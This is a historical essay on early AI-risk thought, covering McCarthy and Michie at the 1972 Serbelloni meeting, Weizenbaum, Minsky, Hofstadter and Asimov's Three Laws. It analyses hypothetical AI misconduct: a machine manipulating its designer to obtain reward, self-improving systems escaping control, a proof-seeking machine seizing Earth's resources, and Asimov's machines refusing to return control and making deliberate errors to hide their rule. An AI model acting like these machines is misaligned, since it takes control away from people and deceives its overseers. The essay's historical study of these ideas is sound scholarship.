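The argument that it was too soon to worry was already familiar. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, considered what people would do if machines became cleverer than they were and started to take over. Judging by the machines of the day, he thought this problem was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. Good had rejected this argument in 1970.

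Powell thinks the Serbelloni group's version of the argument was disingenuous. According to her, McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate", and Balfour also doubted that the time was right. Yet the group spent the week speculating, and filled in forms on which they were asked for dates. She thinks they put off action for two other reasons, which mattered more to some of the men than to others. McCarthy expected AI itself to help people judge policies, so he saw no need to decide on any beforehand, while Michie was defending his funding.

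The source for the McCarthy quotation is weak. Powell takes it from a page in a later book, and she shows that the same page is wrong about him. But McCarthy did hold a similar view, and he gave Michie his reasons in April 1972 when he explained what he would argue at the meeting.

McCarthy believed that people could probably make programs more intelligent than themselves in every way. He thought it might take five years or five hundred, because it still required some fundamental discoveries. (The earliest use of this range by McCarthy that Muehlhauser could find was from 1977.) McCarthy did not expect robots and people ever to live as equals, because a machine as clever as a man would become much cleverer with the next generation of computer. He also did not expect machines to want freedom or power, because somebody would have to program those wants deliberately. He thought it easier and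 better to make programs that advised people on how to reach their goals within set constraints.

The one real danger McCarthy saw was a system that would improve itself in ways its makers did not understand. Some researchers hoped to build one, and he warned that this might be dangerous without precautions. A machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button, for example, might do so more easily by controlling him than by pleasing him.

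Minsky's 1961 remark about drifting values came close to describing this problem, but he did not mention harm to people. McCarthy did, and he described how it would happen. He preferred that people instead first work out what intelligence was and then program it. His warning counts only as a remark under the four grades, but it shows how unreliable a researcher's silence in print can be as evidence of what he thought, because his 1960 and 1969 papers give no reason to suspect that he had ever considered the matter.

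It also qualifies one of Powell's criticisms. She writes that the harms the group foresaw eventually came about through methods they had not considered, namely neural networks instead of hand-written symbolic rules. McCarthy did consider machines that learned from reward and that nobody understood, but he thought they were less likely to succeed and judged existing attempts too primitive to be dangerous.

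His case for waiting depended on the other kind of machine, the adviser. He argued that once researchers understood AI well enough to build it, they would "understand the consequences of alternate policies much better", as Powell quotes him, and could ask the machine itself about them. This is reasonable if the machine is an honest adviser that its makers understand. If the self-improving kind came first, people would be asking for advice from a machine that might have reasons to mislead them. McCarthy gave reasons to hope that his method would produce AI first, but he had no plan in case it didn't.

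The constraints he relied on were real. Michie's *Nature* article describes a program at the Stanford Research Institute that planned how a robot should push objects between rooms. The robot had to get a box into a particular room without a wedge ever being in the same room as a box. Such a planner looks for a way to reach the goal without breaking any stated rule, so it could avoid a neighbour's flower beds if someone had told it to. It would not have helped the owner in Wiener's bottle-factory example, because he didn't foresee the harm and so would not have stated a rule against it.

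### Michie and the Lighthill report

Michie's position was more precarious. Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess the field, and he submitted his survey in 1972. He recommended moving money from building robots to industrial and biomedical applications, and he was especially critical of Michie, whose group had built a robot called FREDDY. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the survey and comments by other scientists, including Michie.

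Lighthill complained that the research had produced too little of use. He divided the field into practical automation, the study of the brain, and work justified only as a bridge between those two. McCarthy objected that this left out the study of intelligent behaviour as a subject in its own right. Work on keeping future machines under control would have had no obvious place in Lighthill's scheme either.

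Powell's evidence that this affected the meeting is mainly the timing. In 1971 Michie planned to discuss only threats, he then learned that the survey would go against him, and by June 1972 the meeting was covering benefits as well. Powell says only that the report might have influenced him, which is about as much as can be concluded from the timing. Gregory's paper and the wish to interest industry could also have led to the change.

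Michie's later conduct does not fit the idea that he played down the dangers to protect his department. He published the takeover results in *Nature* in February 1973, in an article that cites Lighthill's survey as forthcoming. Anyone deciding on his grant could read that about half of those who replied saw more than a negligible risk. Perhaps he thought this did the field no harm, because machines could take over only if AI research succeeded.

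The simpler explanation for the delay, that there was not yet anything to make safe, works best for machines driven by reward. McCarthy said nearly the same about them, and he was probably right that nobody in 1972 could have run a useful experiment on one that manipulated its designer. It doesn't explain well why the group did nothing about programs that people could not understand, because large programs already existed and a researcher could have immediately started trying to write a program that explained them. Michie himself expected cities to build the backbone of these networks with ordinary computing, before any machine was intelligent, yet the signed conclusion tied everything to the progress of machine intelligence.

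So Powell's charge of bad faith seems too strong for McCarthy, who gave coherent reasons and had doubted from the start that the meeting would be useful. But she is right that the group as a whole had more to work on than its members admitted.

### Michie tries again

Michie did not want to wait, and in 1973 he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the social implications of machine intelligence. He planned to consult the same working party, along with expert witnesses on education and politics, which he admitted the meeting had treated "superficially". Balfour had warned him that the others showed "rather little support" for continuing.

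Michie then tried to hold a second meeting on the Greek island of Spetsai, but his attempts failed in 1974, 1975 and 1976 because he could not find enough money or participants. The foundation's director at the villa had remarked in 1972 that the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers", and Michie now looked for such people. He invited the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. His main correspondent on the subject was now Balfour, the banker, rather than an AI researcher.

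In 1977 he raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad. Some time before 1984 he also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would include the social aspects of AI, with the study by Firschein and colleagues as its only preliminary reading.

These failures are some of the best evidence for the weak claim. Michie wanted to start a programme, the highest of the four grades of attention. He was as well placed as anyone in Britain to do it, but his colleagues would not take part. Even if they had, the result might not have been research on safety. He planned forecasts, teaching, and advice from historians and politicians, and Powell mentions no proposal to build the program-understanding programs that Michie had called for in *Nature*.

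Others continued to study AI's effects on society. Rosenberg's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1988) introduced the social issues raised by expert systems, image processing, robots and language-processing programs, and explored how people might misuse each.

### What computers ought not to do

Historians have paid much more attention to Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) than to the Serbelloni meeting. In the book, he attacked his colleagues, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", for not asking what their work was doing to people.

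Weizenbaum set no limit on how intelligent a machine might become, but he argued that its intelligence would be alien to ours because it would not have a human body or grow up among people. In his view, a judge or a psychiatrist needs to understand someone's life from the inside. A machine might sometimes reach the same decision as a good judge, but it would do so on grounds that nobody should accept. He concluded that people should not give computers such tasks, however well the computers performed them.

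Weizenbaum also wanted researchers to give up some projects. He found it obscene to connect an animal's brain to a computer, and he thought speech recognition research would mostly help governments listen in on their citizens.

Weizenbaum's main question was different from the question of AI safety. An engineer who works on safety tries to ensure that a machine judge does what people want. Weizenbaum would have objected to that judge even if it did exactly what people wanted and never made a mistake, so a complete solution to Wiener's problem would not have satisfied him.

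The book does overlap with AI safety where Weizenbaum discusses programs so large, and altered by so many people, that nobody understands them any longer. He argued that people go on obeying such programs while nobody takes responsibility for the results. Green and Michie recorded a very similar danger in 1972. Michie wanted other programs to explain the incomprehensible ones, whereas Weizenbaum wanted people to stop relying on incomprehensible programs for important decisions.

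McCarthy reviewed the book under the title "An Unreasonable Book" and called it moralistic and incoherent. He complained that Weizenbaum condemned research vehemently without saying clearly what he would forbid, and warned that vague moral demands invite abuse by the authorities. Weizenbaum had criticised him for once asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy stood by the question, with "tell" changed to "eventually tell". This reply concerns what machines could learn, and it does not answer Weizenbaum's objection, because he had already granted that a machine might decide some cases correctly.

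Michie's review was a defence of science in general. He wrote that anyone who believed, as he did, that reason and technology were on balance forces for good would react against Weizenbaum's "demagogy". Yet four years earlier he had chosen an article by Weizenbaum as reading for the meeting, and Powell finds a good deal of common ground between the two men. Both feared incomprehensible programs and worried about side effects.

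That common ground was the part of the dispute most relevant to safety, and an engineer could have worked on it without deciding whether science was a force for good. Neither of these replies addressed it. Weizenbaum had made the problem part of his case against AI as a whole, so a reviewer who wanted to defend the field had little reason to concede it.

### A published absence

Powell argues that the dispute also led historians to see Weizenbaum as a lone heretic and everyone else in the field as indifferent. She found only one historical treatment that mentioned the Serbelloni meeting, in *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016) by Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who had written about the field since the 1970s. Boden reported that some researchers had met at Lake Como, but that "John McCarthy refused to join them" because he thought it too soon to speculate.

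The Rockefeller Foundation's papers list McCarthy as an expert speaker. If the foundation drew up that list beforehand, it would show only that the organisers expected him. But Powell also describes the conclusion as signed collectively by the group, and she states without qualification that he attended. Boden's mistake is understandable, since McCarthy had told Michie in April that they might just waste each other's time.

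Nobody could have used Michie's article in *Nature* to correct her, because he gave the place and dates of the meeting but did not name anyone who was there.

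## Minsky and Hofstadter

McCarthy put his clearest warning about self-improving machines in a private letter, so readers of his papers could easily misjudge his views. Minsky published his warnings, but mostly where AI researchers had little reason to look. The fullest is in an afterword to a science-fiction novel.

A newcomer to AI in the 1980s was much more likely to read Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), a theory of how a mind could consist of many small parts that cannot think. They would probably also have read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used logic, drawings and music to explain how thought might arise from mechanical rules. *Essay in the Style of Douglas Hofstadter* mentions that the book won the 1980 Pulitzer Prize for General Nonfiction. The book also drew many readers into the field.

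### Three risks at the back of a novel

In *True Names*, Vinge imagined computer experts who meet in a shared simulated world and find that someone they call the Mailman is taking over the networks. The Mailman sends messages only by teleprinter, after long delays. Erythrina, one of the experts, works out that the Mailman was a program. A government team had tried to write software that would protect large computer systems and slowly grow in power and awareness, whatever mistakes the operators made. The managers cancelled the project, but she guesses that someone carelessly left a copy in the system.

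In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), Minsky predicted that people would soon stop spelling out each step of a procedure. They would instead express their intentions through gestures and examples, and huge "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. Nobody would need to know how that code worked. Minsky welcomed this, but he saw three serious risks in it.

One problem Minsky raised was self-deception. A person writing a program likes to think that he knows what he wants and just can't express it clearly enough. Minsky thought this assumed a false picture of the mind, in which people have unmixed wishes that only need to be expressed better. Suppose a woman asks a machine to organise her working life, and she wants both a promotion and more time with her children. A more precise language would not help her instruct the machine, because she has not decided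 between the two.

Minsky also saw a risk in letting a servant, whether human or machine, choose how to achieve its master's goals. The more methods the servant can use, the more accidents its master is exposed to, and he may discover too late that it misinterpreted his goals. Minsky's examples were Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw". Wiener had used the last two to make the same point, though Minsky did not mention him.

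Minsky called the third risk the "ultimate" one. He thought people would be tempted to design goal-achieving programs that made themselves more and more powerful, partly to gain power and partly to avoid the effort of working out what they wanted. He suggested that someone with three wishes would use the first to find out from the genie what they most wanted. "The slightest accident of careless design" would be enough to make such powerful machines place their goals ahead of ours.

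Minsky's argument improves on Wiener's in one respect. Wiener told people to be sure that a machine's purpose was the one they really desired. If Minsky was right about self-deception, people can't be sure of that just by examining their own wishes, however carefully they write them down.

The step from careless design to a machine with rival goals is much weaker. Minsky did not explain how an accident would produce such goals or why a slight accident would be enough. In 1961 he had described a possible mechanism, writing that a learning machine's values might drift, but he did not use it here. Instead he listed four fictional machines: the robots of *With Folded Hands*, who protect people from themselves; the computer in D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, which decides on its own to save people from an enemy they don't suspect; Arthur C. Clarke's HAL, a spaceship computer that considers its crew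 inadequate to their mission; and the Mailman.

In Vinge's story, Erythrina says that the Mailman was only doing what his designers had made him to do. He was protecting the system from everyone, including its owners. This conflicts with Minsky's description of him as having motives of his very own. The designers gave him too broad a purpose and let him choose the means, so he is an example of the risk Minsky had described just before. Vinge's version is also more plausible, because it doesn't require the machine to acquire new motives from nowhere.

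The afterword still ranks only as a remark on the four grades of attention. Minsky named the dangers and explained two of them well, but he did not require designers to make machines serve people, and he proposed no method.

Anyone who quotes the afterword as evidence from 1984 also has to be careful about which version to use. Probably its best-known sentence, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous", comes from the version Minsky put on the web, which still carries the date 1 October 1984 but has a note that he had revised it considerably. In the text printed in 1984, he wrote only that people aren't made with such simple selves, no matter how they may wish they were. The argument is the same in both, so the mistake does little harm, but he wrote the crisper wording later, at an unknown date.

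Later summaries can also obscure Minsky's point. *History of AI Risk Thought*, by pedrochaves, describes his worry as the difficulty of making AI do what we want because we have trouble "expressing our true desires". Minsky was attacking a belief close to this one, since he denied that people have a settled set of true desires to express.

### What Minsky told *Life*, or didn't

Fourteen years before the afterword, a journalist quoted Minsky on the same subject in much more alarming terms. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) describes a visit to a robot at the Stanford Research Institute and conversations with AI researchers there and at MIT. It appeared on 20 November 1970 in *Life*, one of America's most widely read magazines.

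Besides the forecast of a human-level machine in three to eight years, which Minsky denied having made, Darrach attributed a series of remarks about control to him. They amount to an argument in several steps:

1. People are coming to depend on machines for decisions that affect their survival, and nothing guarantees that the machines will consider people's interests "unless we provide it", which will not be easy.
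2. A computer that can design a better computer will start a spiral that might get out of control.
3. Switching off a system that runs a country's economy would be like cutting off its food supply, and switching off one that defends the country would leave it at the mercy of the Russians.
4. Once computers had control, people might never get it back, and if they were lucky the machines might keep them as pets.

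The third step adds to Wiener's and Good's objections to relying on an off switch. On Minsky's reported view, the operators might know that they should switch the machine off but be unable to bear the losses from doing so.

Darrach was not a careful reporter, and even called Turing "Ronald". But the denial Muehlhauser reports concerns the forecast, and doesn't show that Minsky would have disowned the rest.

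The other remarks can be checked against what Minsky published under his own name. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes a passage from his 1966 *Scientific American* article on AI. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He left open whether people could keep some sort of control of them, "assuming that we would want to". Together with the 1984 afterword, this makes it very likely that he did talk to Darrach about machines that improve themselves and escape control. It doesn't show that he used the words Darrach quoted, and neither text mentions pets.

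According to Darrach, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert believed that the problem of control would have to be solved before anyone put computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. This is the most important remark for the history of AI safety because, if he reported them accurately, they were setting a requirement, which goes further than anything in the afterword. It is also the hardest to rely on, because Darrach paraphrased them instead of quoting them. He added, apparently on his own account, that engineers might program a supercomputer to test its decisions for their value to people, and that it could then write another program to countermand those instructions. If that idea came from someone at MIT, a researcher there had thought about a specific safeguard and how it might fail, but the article doesn't make clear whether the idea came from there.

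The article is much better evidence of what people in the field could have read. After November 1970, only a rather isolated AI researcher in America could have missed the idea that intelligent machines might escape control. Darrach made a version of the weak claim. He admired Minsky for facing the danger, and complained of lesser figures who worked on tiny problems of circuitry and "never once look up from their work". This was a journalist's impression, and he named none of them. The only other researcher he quoted at any length on the danger, Ross Quillian, said that if people and machines ever came into conflict, he would be loyal to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose.

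### The machine that proves a conjecture

Later writers on AI risk often credit Minsky with an example that shows the danger of letting a machine use any means to reach its goal. Someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. To get the computing power it needs, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone in the process.

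The machine in this example has understood its instruction correctly. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that its current computers give it a 60% chance of finding a proof, and that taking over every other computer on Earth would raise this to 61%. If its designers made it value only a proof, it will choose to take over those computers, regardless of what people were doing with them. It doesn't need to be hostile to people or want power for its own sake. The example therefore provides the explanation missing from the end of the afterword, where Minsky wrote that a slight accident would be enough.

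It is uncertain whether Minsky thought of it. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly" originates from him, in slightly different words, and cites no text. In the third edition of their standard textbook, published around the end of 2009, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report that Minsky once suggested something similar, in which the program takes over the Earth's resources to build bigger computers, but they don't say where or when he suggested it. The example is in neither the afterword nor Minsky's 1994 article on the future of robots.

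He may well have said it in a lecture or in conversation, and it would naturally extend his point about leaving servants to choose their own means. But no first-hand source has been found so far, and an undated remark can't be evidence of what AI researchers thought in any particular decade. The only firm limit on the scenario's date comes from the Alignment Forum entry, which refers readers to a longer discussion in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, published in 2001. The scenario was therefore in circulation by then.

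### Goals in *The Society of Mind*

*The Society of Mind* consists of about 270 essays, most of them a page long. Minsky wanted to explain human thought without assuming a thinker inside the head, so he had to explain how a mechanism could want anything. He proposed what he called a difference-engine, which contains a description of a desired situation, compares it with the actual situation, and activates whichever of its parts tend to reduce the differences. An observer who sees it keep going until the differences have disappeared will say that it has a goal.

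This account applies equally to goals that serve people and goals that harm them. It also reduces the problem of giving a machine the right purpose to the fairly precise question of who writes the description of the desired situation and how they check it. Minsky was more interested in how people get their goals. He thought that children learn methods from success and failure, but learn what to want from the praise and blame of the people they are attached to. An engineer who wanted a machine to adopt its makers' values could have started from this idea. But Minsky offered it as a theory of childhood, and calling it a proposal for benevolent machines would be the mistake Skinner warned against.

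Two of Minsky's other essays come close to the subject. In one, he imagined a "B-brain" with no connection to the outside world, which watches a first brain and interrupts it if, for example, it keeps repeating itself. This internal supervisor checks only for competence, so it would interrupt a machine that was stuck but not one that was efficiently doing harm. In the other essay, he explained why people can't directly change how their own minds work. If they could control their own pleasure systems, they could enjoy the feeling of success without achieving anything, and he thought that would be the end of everything. This resembles the reward-seeking machine in McCarthy's 1972 letter, but Minsky's essay is about a danger to the thinker, not to other people.

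Minsky's warnings of 1984 are not in the chapters of *The Society of Mind* on insight and on problems and goals, where a reader would look for them. He apparently had the chance to include them. Among his files is a text that he headed *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), and it contains all three risks. The heading suggests that he was adapting the afterword for the book, and parts of it did end up there, such as the passage on how people understand strange things by comparing them with familiar ones. He may have left out the risks simply because the book was about human minds. A student who read all of this book, his most famous, would have learned hardly anything about what happens when a machine has the wrong goals, even though the book explains a good deal about what goals are.

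### Mind-children

*Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), published in *Scientific American*, was much more cheerful about the future. Minsky wrote that people wear out and learn slowly, and he suspected that as a species they had stopped getting wiser. He expected them to overcome these limits by replacing worn-out organs and then attaching new parts to their brains. Eventually they would replace the whole brain with tiny machines assembled atom by atom, which he pointed out would make them machines themselves.

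When Minsky considered whether machines would replace people, he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He preferred Moravec's idea that people should think of intelligent machines as their "mind-children". Robots would inherit the Earth, he wrote, "but they will be our children".

The answer is reasonable for someone who replaces his own brain a piece at a time, because he has at least some claim to be the same person afterward. It is less satisfactory for a machine that engineers design from scratch, because calling the machine a child doesn't determine its goals. In 1984 Minsky thought that the slightest carelessness could give a powerful machine goals that conflicted with its makers', and the 1994 article has no reply to that worry.

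Minsky thought that designers could make mind-children who thought a million times faster than people, so that half a minute would seem as long to them as a year does to us. Nobody could supervise such a mind step by step because, as Wiener had argued about operators, they would understand too late. Minsky also calculated that if an assembly machine took a week to copy itself, there would be a billion of them in less than a year. The thirty doublings needed would take about seven months. This led to his only direct caution about machines, a single sentence saying that people must always take care with things that can reproduce themselves. He then moved on to the limits of human memory.

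Minsky did ask what mind-children should know, how many of them people should produce, and "who should decide their attributes". The last of these is the central question of benevolent design, but he didn't try to answer it. He raised it in a short passage on the failures of ethics, along with questions about how many people should live on Earth and how they should share the space.

Minsky's cheerfulness in 1994 is compatible with his warnings in 1984. In 1966 he had already questioned whether people would want to keep control. He could welcome machines as successors and still fear that carelessness would produce bad ones. On that view, he had more reason than most people to care how designers chose a machine's goals, because he expected such machines to take over everything.

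### Why he wrote it for science-fiction readers

The simplest explanation for why Minsky's 1984 warnings appeared in an afterword to Vinge's story is that the story called for them. It ended with a program that had nearly conquered the world, so an afterword that ignored the danger would have been odd. The editor of a technical journal would have wanted results, and Minsky had none on this subject. All his examples of runaway machines came from fiction, and readers of the book already knew some of them.

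Fear of his colleagues' disapproval is a less likely reason. In the same year, at the main American AI conference, Minsky and fellow researcher Roger Schank warned that inflated hopes for expert systems would end in disappointment and another loss of funding. Minsky was evidently willing to tell AI researchers bad news when he thought it urgent, which suggests that he didn't think the risks in the afterword were urgent.

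The proportions of the afterword support this. The three risks take up well under a tenth of it, and most of the rest is about why people understand so little of their own minds, a subject Minsky had worked on for years. At the end, he described the focus of his research as finding better ways to relate structures to functions through symbols. He did not connect this work to building a program that understands intentions, though one could argue that such a program would need it. Neither *The Society of Mind* nor the 1994 article develops the argument about risk further.

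Minsky also presented some of the material to people in the computer industry. According to *MarvinMinskySpeaks* (2024), much of his after-dinner speech at the 1985 Personal Computer Forum had appeared in a different form in the afterword, but it isn't clear whether the speech included the warnings.

Minsky returned to the subject of dangerous machines over almost thirty years, in his magazine articles and the afterword, but a historian who read only his 1961 survey and 1986 book would reasonably conclude that he barely thought about it. Technical work, even a lot of it, is therefore poor evidence of what an AI researcher of that time believed, though it is good evidence of what he chose to work on. Minsky's minor writings agree with his technical work on that second point, because he never presented the control of machines as a research problem of his own.

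### Hofstadter's ten questions

Hofstadter's most famous book, *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, gave him a far better opportunity to discuss the danger. The nineteenth of its twenty chapters is about the prospects of AI and ends with a list called "Ten Questions and Speculations". Hofstadter wrote the questions himself, so he could ask anything he liked about intelligent machines. Several of them come very close to the subject of AI safety.

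Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and he thought not. He believed that only a program with general intelligence could do it, and that such a program would be as temperamental as a person. It might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which did not have general intelligence, beat the world champion in 1997, and Hofstadter (2001) called his speculations "a little embarrassing". His prediction is still an example of a machine that refuses to do what its owner built it for. Hofstadter evidently found this charming, but the same refusal would be dangerous in a program that controlled a hospital's oxygen supply.

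Hofstadter answered no to two questions about tuning a program. The first was whether changing a few numbers in its memory could make it cleverer, more creative or more interested in baseball. The second was whether someone could tune it to behave like a particular person. He thought that a program's character would emerge from the interaction of a vast number of small parts, as a person's does, so no single location would contain its intelligence or its tastes. He expected that, like an irresponsible brain surgeon, a programmer who interfered too much with those parts would just damage the program.

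If Hofstadter is right, designers could not make a program benevolent by directly inserting the aim of serving people that Good had asked for. They would have to bring up the program so that kindness emerged, and they could not check the result by reading its memory. Hofstadter drew none of these conclusions. His example of a trait that somebody might want to adjust was an interest in baseball, and he did not consider whether anyone might want to adjust a program's attitude to people.

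He also asked whether AI programs would become "superintelligent", and said he didn't know. He wasn't sure that the idea made sense, or that people could understand such a mind or relate to it. Human intelligence depends partly on the speed of human thought, and a creature that thought much faster or slower might have developed quite different concepts and have little in common with us. He added that a program without a human body would probably have very different views about what was important.

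Good and Wiener feared a very capable machine that does not care about the things people care about. Hofstadter raised both the capability and the indifference within about a page, but he saw the difficulty as one of communication, in which people and the machine might fail to understand each other. He did not mention that the machine might also harm people, or that it might be designed to be kind.

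Hofstadter almost certainly knew that others saw a danger, because in the next chapter he quoted a long extract from Samuel's 1960 reply to Wiener. The extract included Wiener's thesis that machines may transcend their designers' limitations and so be both effective and dangerous. Hofstadter used the exchange to discuss whether a machine can have originality or a will of its own, but he did not address the danger.

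For these reasons, Hofstadter's silence about the danger is stronger evidence than Minsky's in *The Society of Mind*. The danger belongs more obviously in a list of questions about the future of AI than in a theory of the human mind.

A likely explanation is that Hofstadter expected intelligence to bring a human sort of personality with it. His imagined programs get bored, have moods and resist tampering. If a machine has to become something like a person before it can think well, then making it good seems to be part of the ordinary problem of dealing with people, not a separate task for engineers. Deep Blue is evidence against this assumption, at least for chess, because it played extremely well and had no personality.

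### From 1985 to 2023

Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985) collected his columns for *Scientific American* and some other pieces. One of them, *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, is a dialogue among students about whether a machine that passed for human in a typed conversation would really be thinking. A character called Sandy says that the issues are "fundamental to our concept of ourselves". Hofstadter's own interest in AI at the time was likewise in what machines could show people about minds.

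Hofstadter was willing to write about catastrophe. The last part of the same book is about cooperation and nuclear war, and includes a parable about a town whose inhabitants can lower the daily odds of their own destruction by writing postcards, but mostly don't bother. He plainly thought that ordinary people had a duty to act against a danger to everyone. He had also written more about intelligent machines than almost any other popular author, but he did not treat them as a danger of that kind.

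Hofstadter took up the subject in public about fifteen years later. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Moravec had both published books predicting that machines would overtake people within decades, and Hofstadter wanted scientists to debate whether this was plausible. In April 2000 he held a symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". The speakers included Kurzweil, Moravec and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had just published an essay urging scientists to give up some lines of research because they were too dangerous. The symposium was about whether robots would replace people, not how to make them safe.

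Hofstadter remained sceptical about the machines themselves for much longer. When GPT-3 was among the most advanced language models, he still argued in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* that such systems were not conscious, despite their astonishing achievements. In 2023 he told an interviewer that he was terrified and that AI might soon eclipse people. He said he had assumed that machines comparable to the human mind were hundreds of years away, but that rapid recent progress, including systems such as ChatGPT, had destroyed that belief.

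If Hofstadter correctly remembered thinking that intelligent machines were far off, that belief partly explains why he didn't discuss their danger in 1979. He would then be one of the few authors for whom there is direct testimony that they ignored the danger for this reason. But he gave this account more than forty years later, and in 1979 he was willing to speculate about such a machine's taste in poetry.

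## Asimov's Three Laws in fiction and in research

Hofstadter imagined programs that would get bored and refuse to play chess. Nearly forty years earlier, the American writer Isaac Asimov began publishing stories about robots that usually obey, because their manufacturer has built three rules into their brains. Between 1950 and 2005, his Three Laws of Robotics were almost certainly the best-known safety rules for intelligent machines. In the 1990s, two computer scientists tried to program part of one of the laws.

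### A robot running in circles

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, stated the laws in full for the first time. In paraphrase, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey people, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

In the story, two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, and later find it circling the pool. Something there is dangerous to robots. The engineers gave the order casually, so the Second Law drives Speedy forward only weakly. Because this model is so expensive, the manufacturer has strengthened its Third Law, which makes Speedy unusually reluctant to approach danger.

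As written, the laws don't conflict here, because the Third Law always gives way to the Second. Speedy should walk up to the pool even if that destroys it. The plot works only because the robot's brain treats the laws as forces of different strengths instead of ranking them strictly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the order pulls Speedy forward with a strength of 10 at any distance, and that the danger pushes it back with a strength of 1,000 divided by its distance from the pool in metres. At 200 metres the push is 5, so Speedy advances. At 50 metres it is 20, so Speedy retreats. The two forces balance at 100 metres, so Speedy circles the pool at that distance. An urgent order with a strength of 100 would have brought it to within 10 metres.

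One of the engineers breaks the deadlock by exposing himself to heat that would kill him. The First Law outweighs the other two, so Speedy runs to save him.

The company had a sensible reason for strengthening the Third Law, but the change combined badly with a casual order. Asimov wanted to write about problems of this kind because he had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their creator. His own robots, he later wrote, were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), a two-part article for computing professionals, the information technology consultant Roger Clarke quotes this remark and takes the stories seriously as tests of a design.

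Asimov also compared the laws to the safeguards on ordinary tools. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) quotes him as writing in 1983 that such safeguards "apply, as a matter of course, to every tool that human beings use". Electricians use much the same ranking as the laws when they fit a fuse, which carries current as required but destroys itself before the wiring can start a fire. Asimov gave this explanation four decades after *Runaround*, so it may be tidier than his first thoughts, though the story already includes a manufacturer, a product and a design fault.

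### Guarding people from harm

The First Law's ban on harmful inaction saves a life in "Runaround", but in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) it keeps machines in control of the world's economy. These machines have come to apply the law to humanity as a whole. People who manage an economy badly can cause war and famine, so a machine that could manage it better would be allowing harm if it held back. If people ordered it to hand back control, it would have to refuse, because the Laws rank obedience below preventing harm.

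The machines don't announce this. They make small deliberate errors, which Clarke calls "artificial stupidity" and interprets as a way to persuade people that humans still have a role. In the story, some opponents of the machines also lose their posts because of these errors. In 1970, Good described an ultraintelligent machine using a harsher version of the same method. Asimov's chief robot psychologist admits that people can no longer understand the machines, but she is content with the outcome. People have lost control even though the designers succeeded in making the machines benevolent.

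In a 1985 novel, Asimov turned this reasoning into a Zeroth Law, which outranks the others and forbids a robot to injure humanity or let it come to harm. One character objects that a robot can point to an injured person but not to an injured humanity. Clarke remarks that this kind of robot takeover differs from those in earlier fiction only in that it needs no force.

Jack Williamson had published a much darker version of the idea in 1947. In *With Folded Hands*, machines with a directive to guard people from harm decide that almost everything people do is risky, so they take over people's lives. Their inventor had wanted to stop people from destroying themselves in war, so he protected the directive against any human interference, which leaves him unable to change it when he sees the results.

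The two stories differ mainly in what their machines count as harm. Asimov's machines hide that they rule, partly because knowing it would hurt people's pride. Williamson's ignore people's wish to run their own lives and treat unhappiness as a medical condition. Williamson also showed that making a rule tamper-proof prevents anyone from correcting it. Clarke raised the same problem for real systems, warning that a later society might struggle to replace the values built into its machines, especially if programmers had scattered them through the code.

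### Whether a story counts

Some writers count these stories as early thought about safe machines because Asimov stated a requirement for benevolent design and then spent decades exploring how it could fail. Eden argues that Asimov assumed intelligent machines would need safeguards. Muehlhauser's timeline lists three of Asimov's works alongside Williamson's as sources for the idea that human values are too complex to capture in a simple rule.

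Others answer that the laws were made for telling stories, and Asimov's own remarks support this. He wrote that he was relieved there was "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws" to provide conflicts for new plots, whereas an engineer writing a safety rule wants as little ambiguity as possible. The philosopher Chris Stokes, quoted on Slashdot in 2019, argues that the First Law fails because language is ambiguous and because some ethical problems have no simple answer. In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods argue that applying the laws to present-day robots causes problems immediately, and they propose a different set based on what people and robots can realistically do together.

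The main technical objection is that Asimov never explained how a machine would represent "harm" or "a human being", leaving this to his robots' fictional "positronic" brains. Murphy gives a real example of the difficulty in *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, on her CRASAR website. She heard a researcher tell the press that his robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was only avoiding sources of heat, so it would presumably also steer around a radiator and might hit someone in a well-insulated coat.

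Researchers who have used the laws more recently have had to fill the same gap. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a test in which a robot can intercept a person walking towards a dangerous place. The programmers marked the dangerous places in advance and ranked actions under the First Law by how far they kept the person from those places. *TrustAgent* (2024) includes the laws among the safety rules for programs based on language models, but reports that such abstract rules may give too little guidance in specific situations.

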